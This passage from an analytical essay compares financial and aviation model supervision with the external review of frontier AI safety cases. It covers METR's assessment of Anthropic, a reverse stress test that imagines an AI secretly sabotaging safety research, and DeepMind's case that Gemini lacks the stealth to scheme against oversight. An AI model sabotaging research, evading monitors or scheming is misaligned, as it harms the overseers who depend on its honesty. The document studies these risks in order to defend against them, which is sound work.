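The 2025 test covered 22 banks, whose combined capital ratio fell by 1.8 percentage points. RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025) notes that the Federal Reserve attributed this unusually small fall partly to "unintended volatility" in its own models. Bank trade associations had sued in December 2024, arguing that the Federal Reserve should publish its models and scenarios for comment, and it did so in October 2025.

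In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep banks' buffers at their existing levels until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of the comments. It therefore ran the 2026 test with largely unchanged models and did not use the results to set buffers. Barr dissented from the vote because he wanted buffers that reflected the banks' latest risks.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve finalised the changes by a vote of 6 to 1. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Fed would seek public comment on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging will begin in 2028, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings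 in capital requirements without materially changing total requirements.

Barr, again the only dissenter, had objected to the proposal in October 2025 partly because of its new models. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected a new revenue model to largely offset this, but Barr doubted it would. Changing part of the supervisor's model can therefore shift projected capital ratios by more than half of the 1.8-point fall projected in the 2025 test.

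### Bad scenarios and bad models

When a stress test misses a disaster, the fault may be in the scenario or in the model. A supervisor can find out which by rerunning the old model with the conditions that actually occurred. Suppose a supervisor tested mortgages against a 10 percent fall in house prices and projected losses of 2 percent, but prices then fell 30 percent and losses reached 9 percent. If the old model projects losses of 8 percent for a 30 percent fall, most of the error came from the scenario, but if it projects 3 percent, most of the error came from the model.

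Both the model and the scenario were at fault in the US stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, used the test to set their capital. In September 2008 the government had to take control of both companies. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined how the test modelled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found that the regulator had never revised the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and that the house-price scenario was not severe enough. A model that nobody updates will keep predicting defaults from the behaviour of earlier borrowers even if lenders start to accept riskier ones. The Federal Reserve tries to avoid this by recalibrating its models with new data each year.

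Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, comfortably passed the European stress test in July 2011. That October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it and break it up. Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and lenders stopped renewing that borrowing as they became more worried about European government debt. The test measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses. A harsher scenario for government bonds would have lowered Dexia's capital ratio, but even an accurate projection of capital doesn't show whether a bank can keep borrowing. The European test also relied on the banks' own calculations under common rules, so it was not fully a challenger model.

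A different gap became apparent in 2023. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios in the preceding years were recessions in which interest rates fell or stayed low. Instead, inflation rose and rates went up sharply. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year loses about a fifth of its value if the market rate rises to 4 percent, and many banks held large amounts of such bonds. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after it sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The main fault was in the scenario, since a model can't project losses from a rate rise that nobody enters. However, a better scenario alone would not have exposed Silicon Valley Bank's risk, because the bank was not yet subject to the test.

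In the 2026 scenario too, the ten-year interest rate falls, by 1.8 percentage points. This raises the price of the bonds that banks already own, so a bank with too many long-term bonds would look safer than it is. The Bank of England's 2025 scenario instead combined a recession with higher global interest rates, as FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test* reported. Supervisors can address this problem by running several different scenarios. When Barr was in charge of bank supervision, the Federal Reserve ran extra scenarios that did not affect capital requirements, including one with high inflation and a weak economy. Under its 2026 rule, the Federal Reserve will test banks with large trading operations against two market shocks each year and count whichever causes the larger loss.

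### Should the supervisor publish its model?

Banks can adjust their holdings to suit a model they can read. If the model is secret, outsiders can't check it for mistakes, and banks have to guess what it will penalise. Leitner and Williams (2023) formally analyse the choice between publishing the model and keeping it secret in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*.

Suppose a bank would earn $2 million from a loan that would also benefit the wider economy, but failing the stress test would cost it $10 million. The bank will lend only if it thinks the loan has less than a 20 percent chance of making it fail. If the model is secret and the bank puts that chance at 30 percent, it refuses the loan, even if the loan would have passed. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank makes the loan, but it can also make every bad loan that the model wrongly classifies as safe.

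The regulator could keep the model secret and make the test easier until the bank's estimate fell below 20 percent. Leitner and Williams show that this solves the problem of refused loans, but that some disclosure may still be better if a capital shortage would do little damage, because gaming then harms society less. Some disclosure may also be better if banks have a strong appetite for risk, perhaps because they would gamble on a secret test anyway.

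They also work out which models a regulator should disclose. The regulator's possible models are ranked along a scale. If disclosure may only increase or only decrease along the scale, the best policy is a cutoff, with disclosure on one side and secrecy on the other. Without that restriction, the best policy is single-peaked: disclosure becomes more likely up to some point on the scale and less likely after it. A regulator can therefore publish some models and keep others secret. But the right choice depends on how much harm gaming would do, and Barr points out that the Federal Reserve's proposal accepted that gaming would increase without trying to estimate by how much.

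Barr's best evidence for secrecy comes from the late 2010s, when some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession. The contracts reduced projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks but would have given little protection, because renewing them would have become extremely expensive once a recession began. Barr compares publishing the models and scenarios to handing out exam questions in advance. Banks could also crowd into assets whose risk the published model understates, so an error in that model would weaken the whole banking system. Banks will also complain about the parts of a model that raise their capital requirements but not the parts that understate risk, so responding to their comments would tend to weaken the test over time.

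The best case for publication is that supervisors make mistakes that outsiders could find. Kupiec's *A regulatory stress test to-do list* argues that secrecy prevents independent checks of the models' accuracy, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources. In 2025, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that public feedback would give the Fed a chance to correct any deficiencies in its models before it set new buffers. Secrecy may also be unfair, since a bank whose capital requirement depends on a secret formula can't show that the formula is wrong.

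The evidence from past tests doesn't clearly favour either side. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013) describes the test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as "fully disclosed", and publication didn't lead the regulator to fix the test. But the recession contracts that Barr describes appeared while the Federal Reserve gave only limited information about its models. Banks only had to guess that the next scenario would again be a deep recession, and supervisors eventually dealt with the practice by other means.

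A supervisor can also publish its model but withhold the scenario until after the date on which it measures banks' capital. Outsiders could then check the model, and banks would have less opportunity to prepare for a particular scenario. In the 2026 round, the Federal Reserve proposed its scenarios in October 2025, and the final ones were very similar. The test started from banks' capital at the end of December, so banks had about two months to adjust. Barr prefers to stop using the test to set capital requirements, which would remove much of the reason to game it. He would then have to replace the buffers with fixed requirements, which would match each bank's risks less closely.

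### A challenger to a safety case

The Federal Reserve can build its models because banks have made millions of loans and recorded which ones defaulted. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a regulator's own model for checking a developer's safety case would rely much more on judgement.

The simplest challenger is an independent threat model, a list of the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe, drawn up by people who have not seen the developer's list. Ecologists use a method for estimating the size of animal populations that could also estimate how many threats both lists miss. Suppose the developer lists eight pathways, as Anthropic did in August 2026, and the supervisor's team lists ten, of which five are the same. If the two lists are independent, the estimated total is

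(8 × 10) ÷ 5 = 16

The two teams have found 13 different pathways between them, so about three are still missing. If seven pathways had overlapped, the teams would have found 11 in total and the estimate would also be about 11, so the lists would look complete. But two teams that think alike will also produce lists that overlap heavily, so the method is useful only if the supervisor's team brings different knowledge. Even then, it gives only a rough estimate of how many threats are missing and doesn't identify them.

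A more ambitious challenger would estimate the size of the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes such a model for cyberattacks. The model's builders chose a set of attack scenarios and used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk from each when attackers made little or no use of AI. They expressed this baseline as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. They then chose measurable indicators of how much AI helps attackers and estimated how each would change the factors in the network.

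The baseline is easier to check than the rest, because cyberattacks happen often. To estimate the effect of AI, the builders relied on a Delphi study of nine cybersecurity experts, a procedure in which experts can revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. They also collected estimates from large language models, which one expert reviewed for implausible values. Using language-model estimates is a weakness in a challenger, because the models may share blind spots with the AI systems whose danger they are estimating. A companion paper on the method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), had advisers from outside AI, including the safety engineer John McDermid and the risk analyst Vicki Bier, which could help with shared assumptions.

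The experts gave ranges as well as single figures, and the builders combined these by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor from its range, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible harm. Uncertainty grows quickly when factors are multiplied. Suppose harm is the product of four factors, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage done, and each could be three times higher or lower than its central estimate. The total could then be about nine times higher or lower if the errors are independent, and 81 times higher or lower if they are all in the same direction.

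Linking the risk to measurable indicators lets assessors say in advance what evidence would change a rating, which Anthropic had not done for its misalignment rating. But the argument about secrecy also applies here. If a supervisor published the indicators and tied restrictions to them, a developer would have a reason to keep its AI system's scores just below the level that triggered the restrictions.

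Challenger models also need the developer's data. Where data is missing, a supervisor could do as the Federal Reserve does and assume a conservative value. For example, if a developer couldn't say what share of an AI system's activity its monitoring covers, the supervisor could assume a low share, which would give the developer a reason to measure it.

### When the two models disagree

Suppose a developer's model puts the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and the supervisor's model puts the chance of the same catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong, but the gap between them doesn't show which one, or whether both are.

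Smaller gaps may mean very little. If each model's figure could easily be nine times too high or too low, as in the earlier calculation, two unbiased models with independent errors would differ by a factor of more than 22 about one time in ten. A supervisor that challenged a developer over a tenfold difference would often be reacting to random error. A much smaller difference would matter between two value-at-risk models, since banks' figures for the same holdings usually agree much more closely.

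Outcomes can eventually settle a dispute about ordinary bank losses. Until then, the Federal Reserve's figure prevails, even if it is less accurate, because the rules base the capital requirement on it. An AI supervisor could adopt a similar rule and require safeguards that match the higher risk estimate until the developer resolves the difference. This would be cautious, but it would make the supervisor's mistakes binding on developers. A supervisor that feared blame for a disaster could also keep choosing pessimistic assumptions.

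Comparing the two models factor by factor is more useful. In the example of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the models might have similar estimates of how much harm a misaligned AI system could do and how often safeguards would fail, but differ a hundredfold on the probability that such a system exists. The supervisor then knows which evidence to examine. It still can't tell from the comparison which estimate is right, and the estimates that match may be wrong in both models.

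### Starting from the catastrophe

A reverse stress test avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require the supervisor to estimate how likely a disaster is. The supervisor starts with the disaster and works out what could cause it. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of bonds that lose about 6 percent of their value for every one-point rise in interest rates. If it had to sell the bonds, a two-point rise would wipe out its capital. Anyone who asked what could destroy this bank would identify rising interest rates, even if rates fell in every official scenario.

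The supervisor could ask an AI developer to suppose that an AI system has spent six months sabotaging safety research without anyone noticing. The developer would then have to explain which of its assumptions must have failed. The system must have had a reason to sabotage the research and been able to hide that reason during testing. Monitoring must have missed the sabotage or not been running, and the staff who used the research must have noticed nothing odd. METR's pilot assessment similarly began with a rogue deployment.

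The exercise is most useful for finding a single failure that defeats several safeguards. For example, an AI system that is good enough at concealment could get past pre-release testing, monitoring and staff review, so multiplying their separate failure rates would understate the risk.

Developers could also be asked to calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be before the decision changed. In the invented figures used earlier for Anthropic's risk model, expected harm was 4 per 10,000 if Claim 1 was true and 170 if it was false. If d is the chance that Claim 1 is false, and the supervisor will tolerate expected harm of 20 per 10,000, then the limit is where

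4 × (1 − d) + 170 × d = 20

This makes d just under 10 percent. The developer has to justify being more than 90 percent confident in Claim 1, but doesn't have to prove it beyond doubt. People who put the probability that Claim 1 is false at 1 percent or 5 percent can all accept the developer's decision, but anyone who puts it at 30 percent can't.

A reverse stress test doesn't assign probabilities, so a supervisor can't use it alone to rebut a developer who dismisses the chain of failures as too unlikely to matter. The test also covers only the routes to disaster that the people running it can imagine. For that reason, the supervisor should choose the starting catastrophe, preferably one missing from the developer's risk model.

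## Inspecting the model inside the firm

An inspector with access to a firm's files and staff can check how people build, change and use a risk model without deciding whether its theory is right. Suppose a bank reports a value-at-risk of $10 million for one date. The inspector can trace that figure back through the program that produced it to the holdings and prices that went in. This trail is called data lineage. If it shows that the program never received the holdings of the bank's Singapore office, the figure is wrong whether or not the model's theory is right.

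The change log shows who altered the model, when and why. A bank can usually defend any one change, so an inspector learns more from the direction of many changes. Suppose a bank made 12 changes in a year and 11 or more of them lowered its reported risk. If each change were equally likely to go either way, this would happen about 0.3 percent of the time. There may be an innocent reason, such as a very cautious first version that staff are refining, but the bank should have to show it. Inspectors can apply the same test to overrides, where staff replace the model's answer with their own.

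Staff often know about a fault before the regulator does. An inspector can read the validators' objections, find out who overruled them, and interview the model's developers without their managers present. Staff may have learned not to write objections down, so a file without any isn't necessarily a good sign.

The inspector can also check whether managers rely on the model themselves. The "use test" in European banking rules requires a bank to use its model in running the business as well as in calculating capital. If loan officers set interest rates from a higher estimate of default, the bank probably doesn't believe the one it gave the supervisor. An inspector could have asked the German banks that Behn and colleagues studied why they charged more for loans whose official risk estimates were low.

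### Two hundred investigations

The largest published exercise of this kind is the *Targeted Review of Internal Models* by the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's most important banks. The ECB began the review in early 2016 because banks' capital figures seemed to vary for reasons unrelated to risk. It and national supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, and the ECB published the results in April 2021.

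The inspectors recorded over 5,800 findings and rated about 30 percent of them high-severity, based on their actual or potential effect on the bank's finances, capital or controls. Serious findings were common in every type of model.

| What the inspectors examined | How often they made at least one high-severity finding |
|---|---|
| Chance of default, loans to households and small firms | 67% of investigations |
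| Loss after default, same loans | 95% of investigations that covered it |
| Chance of default and loss after default, types of loan that rarely default | 96% of investigations |
| Value-at-risk and stressed value-at-risk methods | About 60% of market risk investigations |
| Incremental risk charge | Just over 80% of banks using such a model |
| Validation and governance of counterparty risk models | 60% of investigations |

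The incremental risk charge is also the measure on which banks disagreed most in the EBA's 2025 exercise. For loans that rarely default, some banks had trouble finding representative data, and a few did not base their loss estimates on past losses. An inspector can discover these problems by asking what each estimate is based on.

Despite this, the ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, with restrictions on some. It issued or prepared 253 decisions, and 74 percent of them contained at least one limitation, such as a ban on using the model for certain loans or an order to raise one of its estimates. The ECB estimated that the limitations, together with model changes it approved during the review, would increase the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. This lowered banks' core capital ratios by an average of 0.71 percentage points,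 for example from 14 percent to about 13.3 percent.

The 12 percent doesn't measure how far banks had biased their estimates in their own favor. The ECB acted at once wherever a breach of the rules had led a bank to hold too little capital, which pushes the total upwards. It also attributed some findings to unclear guidance and to differences in how countries had interpreted the same rules. The review left out operational risk and covered only the most important credit models. Nobody planted known faults in the banks' models beforehand, so the 5,800 findings don't show how many faults the inspectors missed.

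The orders the ECB could give depended on how precise the rules were. Inspectors tended to tell a bank to change its method if the rules prescribed one, as they did for calculating a default rate. Where banks could design their own approach, inspectors more often asked for better documentation, analysis and justification. AI developers design almost all of their risk models themselves, so an inspector working under today's rules would mostly ask them to justify their models better.

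### What a bank now has to keep on file

The ECB (2026) expects a bank to document each internal model well enough for a qualified outsider to understand it independently and replicate its development and implementation. The documents should include the results of validation and of implementation testing, which checks that the bank's program does what the design describes. The ECB's guide places validation before supervisory approval in a model's life cycle and has separate principles for internal audit. The only change the June 2026 edition lists from the 2025 edition is the removal of material on one credit estimate, for which the EBA is preparing its own guidelines.

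Banks also have to keep a register of their models, including any bought from vendors. It should list each model's owner, use, approval date, restrictions, main weaknesses and version history. Using an unregistered model is a fault, and an inspector can find it without any theory by comparing the register with the programs actually running.

The guide's requirement for consistent staff judgements would suit AI developers particularly well. When banks rely on staff to judge whether a borrower is unlikely to repay, the ECB expects them to give clear instructions and check regularly that different people don't label cases in systematically different ways. Anthropic's staff make similar judgements when they choose between "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". An inspector could ask two groups of them to rate the same evidence separately. If one group kept choosing the more reassuring term, the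 final rating would depend partly on who had written it.

### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies seem likely to default. The office's value-at-risk had exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its reported value-at-risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million.

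*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the portfolio's face value roughly tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The portfolio lost about $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March, and its losses had reached at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. In May JPMorgan abandoned the new model and corrected the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

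JPMorgan's management task force reported in January 2013 that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets and copied data by hand from one to another. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate goes from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, dividing the change of 0.2 by the average, 2.1, gives a movement of 9.5 percent, while dividing by the sum, 4.2, gives 4.8 percent. The task force thought the error had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The new model also differed from the old one in other ways, so the error may not explain the whole fall.

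Most of the warning signs were in writing. The bank's validators, the Model Review Group, had noted that the manual process was prone to error, and they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. Emails showed traders' managers pressing for a quick approval, and the task force saw some evidence that the pressure had worked. Senior executives knew about the limit breaches, because they had approved a temporary increase in the limit. The Senate report found that the bank's main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had received notices of the breaches and of the coming model change but did not follow them up at the time.

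A supervisor could have asked JPMorgan to run both models on the same day's holdings and account for the $66 million difference step by step. Someone would have had to work through a few rates by hand, and would probably have noticed the wrong divisor. The validators apparently didn't pursue the difference because they and the office both believed the old model was too cautious, so they expected a lower figure. A firm should have to explain a change that gives the expected result as fully as one that doesn't, especially if the change also brings the firm back under a limit.

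### The 737 MAX

Boeing changed software on the 737 MAX after engineers had assessed its hazards. The software, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres. That version needed signals from two kinds of sensor to switch on, and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The new version could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and a false reading from a single sensor could trigger it. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

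Boeing's hazard assessment had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the level below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". US rules don't allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so a worse rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the aircraft (2020) found no sign that Boeing had shared this with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the design.

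Boeing considered the 2016 change and kept the rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect changes to MCAS. It also found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in a 2020 timeline of the certification that the FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had been extended to low speeds, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training told investigators they did not.

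The FAA could have asked which parts of the hazard assessment Boeing had redone since quadrupling how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, and who had signed them. An inspector needs no special knowledge of aerodynamics to compare the 0.6 degrees in one document with the 2.5 degrees in another. The FAA could then have asked what would happen if the one sensor failed. An inspector who read Boeing's internal correspondence would have found a 2015 email in which an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure.

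JPMorgan's supervisor and the FAA each had relevant information but did not put it together. Approving a model or hazard assessment once gives little protection if the firm can later change it, or what it describes, without a new check. An inspector of a frontier developer would have many changes to track. Anthropic's August 2026 report, for instance, listed an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to its safety policy since February. The new threshold may well be better, but an inspector would want the same AI systems rated against both thresholds to see whether the change had altered the result.

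### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic set that threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, each new system may arrive sooner and leave less time to check that the last one was safe. Before reaching the threshold, the company plans to make its AI systems harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. If it crossed the threshold without noticing, it would not have those precautions in place when they were due.

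METR came closer to an inspection in this review than in its October desk review. At Anthropic's invitation, it examined company data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 on Anthropic's unreleased AI systems, on training and computing power, and on how much staff used AI agents. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of materials, which also includes internal surveys, forecasts for a future system and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

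On 5 November METR published two documents. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast research was moving. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the August risk model. METR agreed that the systems covered in July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

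Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Working from the private figures, METR got 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators.

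"Less than 2" describes 1.2 as accurately as 1.97, though the two estimates require different preparations. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic chose its wording because it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But nobody can measure research speed to within 2 percent, so an estimate of 1.97 was almost no evidence that the company was still below the threshold. Whether Anthropic was shading the result or was just ordinarily confident in its best guess, an outsider could have found the discrepancy only by comparing the two versions.

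Access to unreleased AI systems also changed the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic's published documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given a speedup of 1.7 times. With the newer systems included, benchmark scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). A supervisor who examined only released products would have relied on old evidence. METR also ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty.

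The interviews and polls needed more caution. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the most capable internal system estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster but still waits a week for each experiment may hardly speed up the project. Company records suggested a more modest effect. Rodriguez reports that by August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, under human supervision.

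METR (2026) had found a plainer mistake in an earlier check of the same part of Anthropic's reporting. In its May review of the February report, which also drew on some non-public material, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support a strong conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. An examiner can therefore reject a firm's reasoning and accept its conclusion, and a supervisor should record both judgements. If the supervisor records only that the conclusion was accepted, the firm has little reason to repair the argument before its next system, when the outside evidence may be less reassuring.

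### Doubts about METR's finding

The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the estimate. Anthropic's Mythos system came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that once Ord allowed for this, the benchmark scores implied progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. Ord's objection is reasonable and Shlegeris may be right, but outsiders can't settle the matter without the redacted evidence.

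METR's staff also disagreed among themselves, as Chan and Huamani mention in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, and METR warned that the speedup might be confined to tasks that are easy to grade. METR changed its view of what might slow progress several times as it received more detailed information. A reviewer who stopped after five weeks might have reported a different conclusion with equal confidence. Eleven weeks may have been long enough, but the only way to know is to check whether further documents still change the conclusion.

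METR's review covered Anthropic's AI systems as of 15 July, but Anthropic finished training two more, known as Model 3 and Model 4, while the review was under way. The ECB could spend five years on its review because a bank may use the same credit model for a decade. A five-year review of a frontier developer's risk model would be out of date by the time it was finished, so AI inspections would probably have to run continuously and concentrate on what had changed.

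According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed its own line. It based this on the current pace and what it expects from its next systems. The filing came months after the August report, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Still, an inspector applying the use test should compare what a developer tells investors, its board and its planners with what it writes in its safety case. If a developer's budget for next year is based on AI doubling the pace of research, the developer should not assume a smaller speedup in a safety case dated the same week.

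### Dangers that nobody recorded

All these checks compare one record with another: a formula with its description, a private report with a public one, or a revised design with an old assessment. They are good at finding poor execution, and they can find shading that left traces in drafts and change logs. They cannot find a danger that nobody at the firm thought of, because there is no record of it to compare.

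Inspectors can find some omissions by starting from the firm's operations instead of its risk model. Auditors similarly pick goods in a warehouse and look for them in the accounts, because starting from the accounts would never reveal goods that nobody had entered. An inspector who began with a list of all the places where people could use Claude, perhaps taken from computing bills, would have found the contractor platforms where the biology classifiers were off and asked which part of Anthropic's February report covered them. Checking every statement in the report would not have revealed those platforms.

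This works only for dangers connected to something the firm has on a list. METR did find that the February argument omitted the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. But access to the files made little difference, because METR found the omission by thinking about the subject, and anyone who knew the subject could have noticed it in the text.

Boeing's simulator tests show how an omission can survive a careful inspection. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by making the tail move as MCAS would move it, without simulating the sensor failure that might cause the movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude while the pilots were trying to work out why the nose kept dropping. Boeing's test plan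 did not include these alarms, so an inspector who checked the tests against the plan could have found nothing missing.

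## Reviewing the argument of a safety case

A reviewer can test the argument of a safety case by asking whether each conclusion follows from the evidence and what else could go wrong. In doing so, the reviewer may find a danger that nobody at the firm recorded. The reviewer's findings are judgements too, since nobody can rerun an argument to check them.

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped into a bay near the base of the wing and touched a duct carrying very hot air. The duct had run through that bay for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had examined the bay for the Nimrod's safety case, which it completed with the Ministry of Defence in 2005. BAE Systems rated a fuel leak there as improbable, although leaks were common in the fleet.

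Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the crash. Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. But the RAF had only added mid-air refuelling in 1982, so part of that record came from flying without it. BAE left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified", while giving the ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, approved the safety case without reading BAE's reports, which showed the unresolved hazards.

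### Arguing for safety and against it

Nancy Leveson, the software safety engineer who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, thinks safety cases themselves encourage this kind of failure. She argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She would have engineers try to show that it is unsafe instead.

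Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had used safety cases more than the idea itself. The inquiry recommended keeping them, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases" to keep writers focused on the dangers. Defenders of safety cases can also point out that other methods don't remove the bias. Boeing had to produce hazard assessments for the 737 MAX, but no overall safety case, and it still relied on an optimistic assumption about how fast pilots would react.

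A more practical reply to Leveson's objection, which accepts most of it, is to have the developer argue for safety and someone else argue against it. This works only if the reviewer tries to find faults. QinetiQ had roughly the reviewer's job on the Nimrod. But a reviewer who finds something wrong with every safety case, including the sound ones, doesn't help a supervisor tell the sound ones from the faulty ones, so the reviewer has to find the objections that would change the decision.

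### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when an AI system knowingly and covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann et al., 2025), which sets out the safety case, claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable system, could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it was misaligned. The researchers therefore did not have to prove that Gemini was aligned, which would have been harder.

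The argument uses two abilities. Stealth is the ability to work out how people are overseeing a system and get around it. Situational awareness is the ability to reason about what one is, where one is running and how people are using one. Write H for severe harm, S for stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and A for basic situational awareness. Then the argument is

H requires both S and A

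Gemini lacks S, or lacks A

so Gemini cannot cause H

DeepMind supported the first line with published research and its own analysis of threats. As part of that analysis, it argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second line, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found no worrying level of either. The argument is logically valid, so a critic has to dispute one of the first two lines or show that the conclusion is too narrow to justify the decision.

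*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes a review by a team of six. Each person spent about a day a week on it for three months, which comes to about four person-months in total. They had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had not worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise they worked from public documents. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, one of the six authors credited with writing the review, helped develop. Reviewers using this method check whether any credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The team also followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was not safe.

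### Fixing the claim

A reviewer first has to establish what the developer is claiming. This was harder than expected with DeepMind's safety case, which worded its claim differently in different places. The diagram stated that the AI system "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text mostly limited this to harm through scheming, and the abstract called the system "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. Read literally, the diagram also rules out severe harm that a misaligned system causes openly or by mistake.

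DeepMind did not define severe harm in the safety case. In another paper, it described such harm as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues needed a threshold to continue, so they chose one from government sources: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

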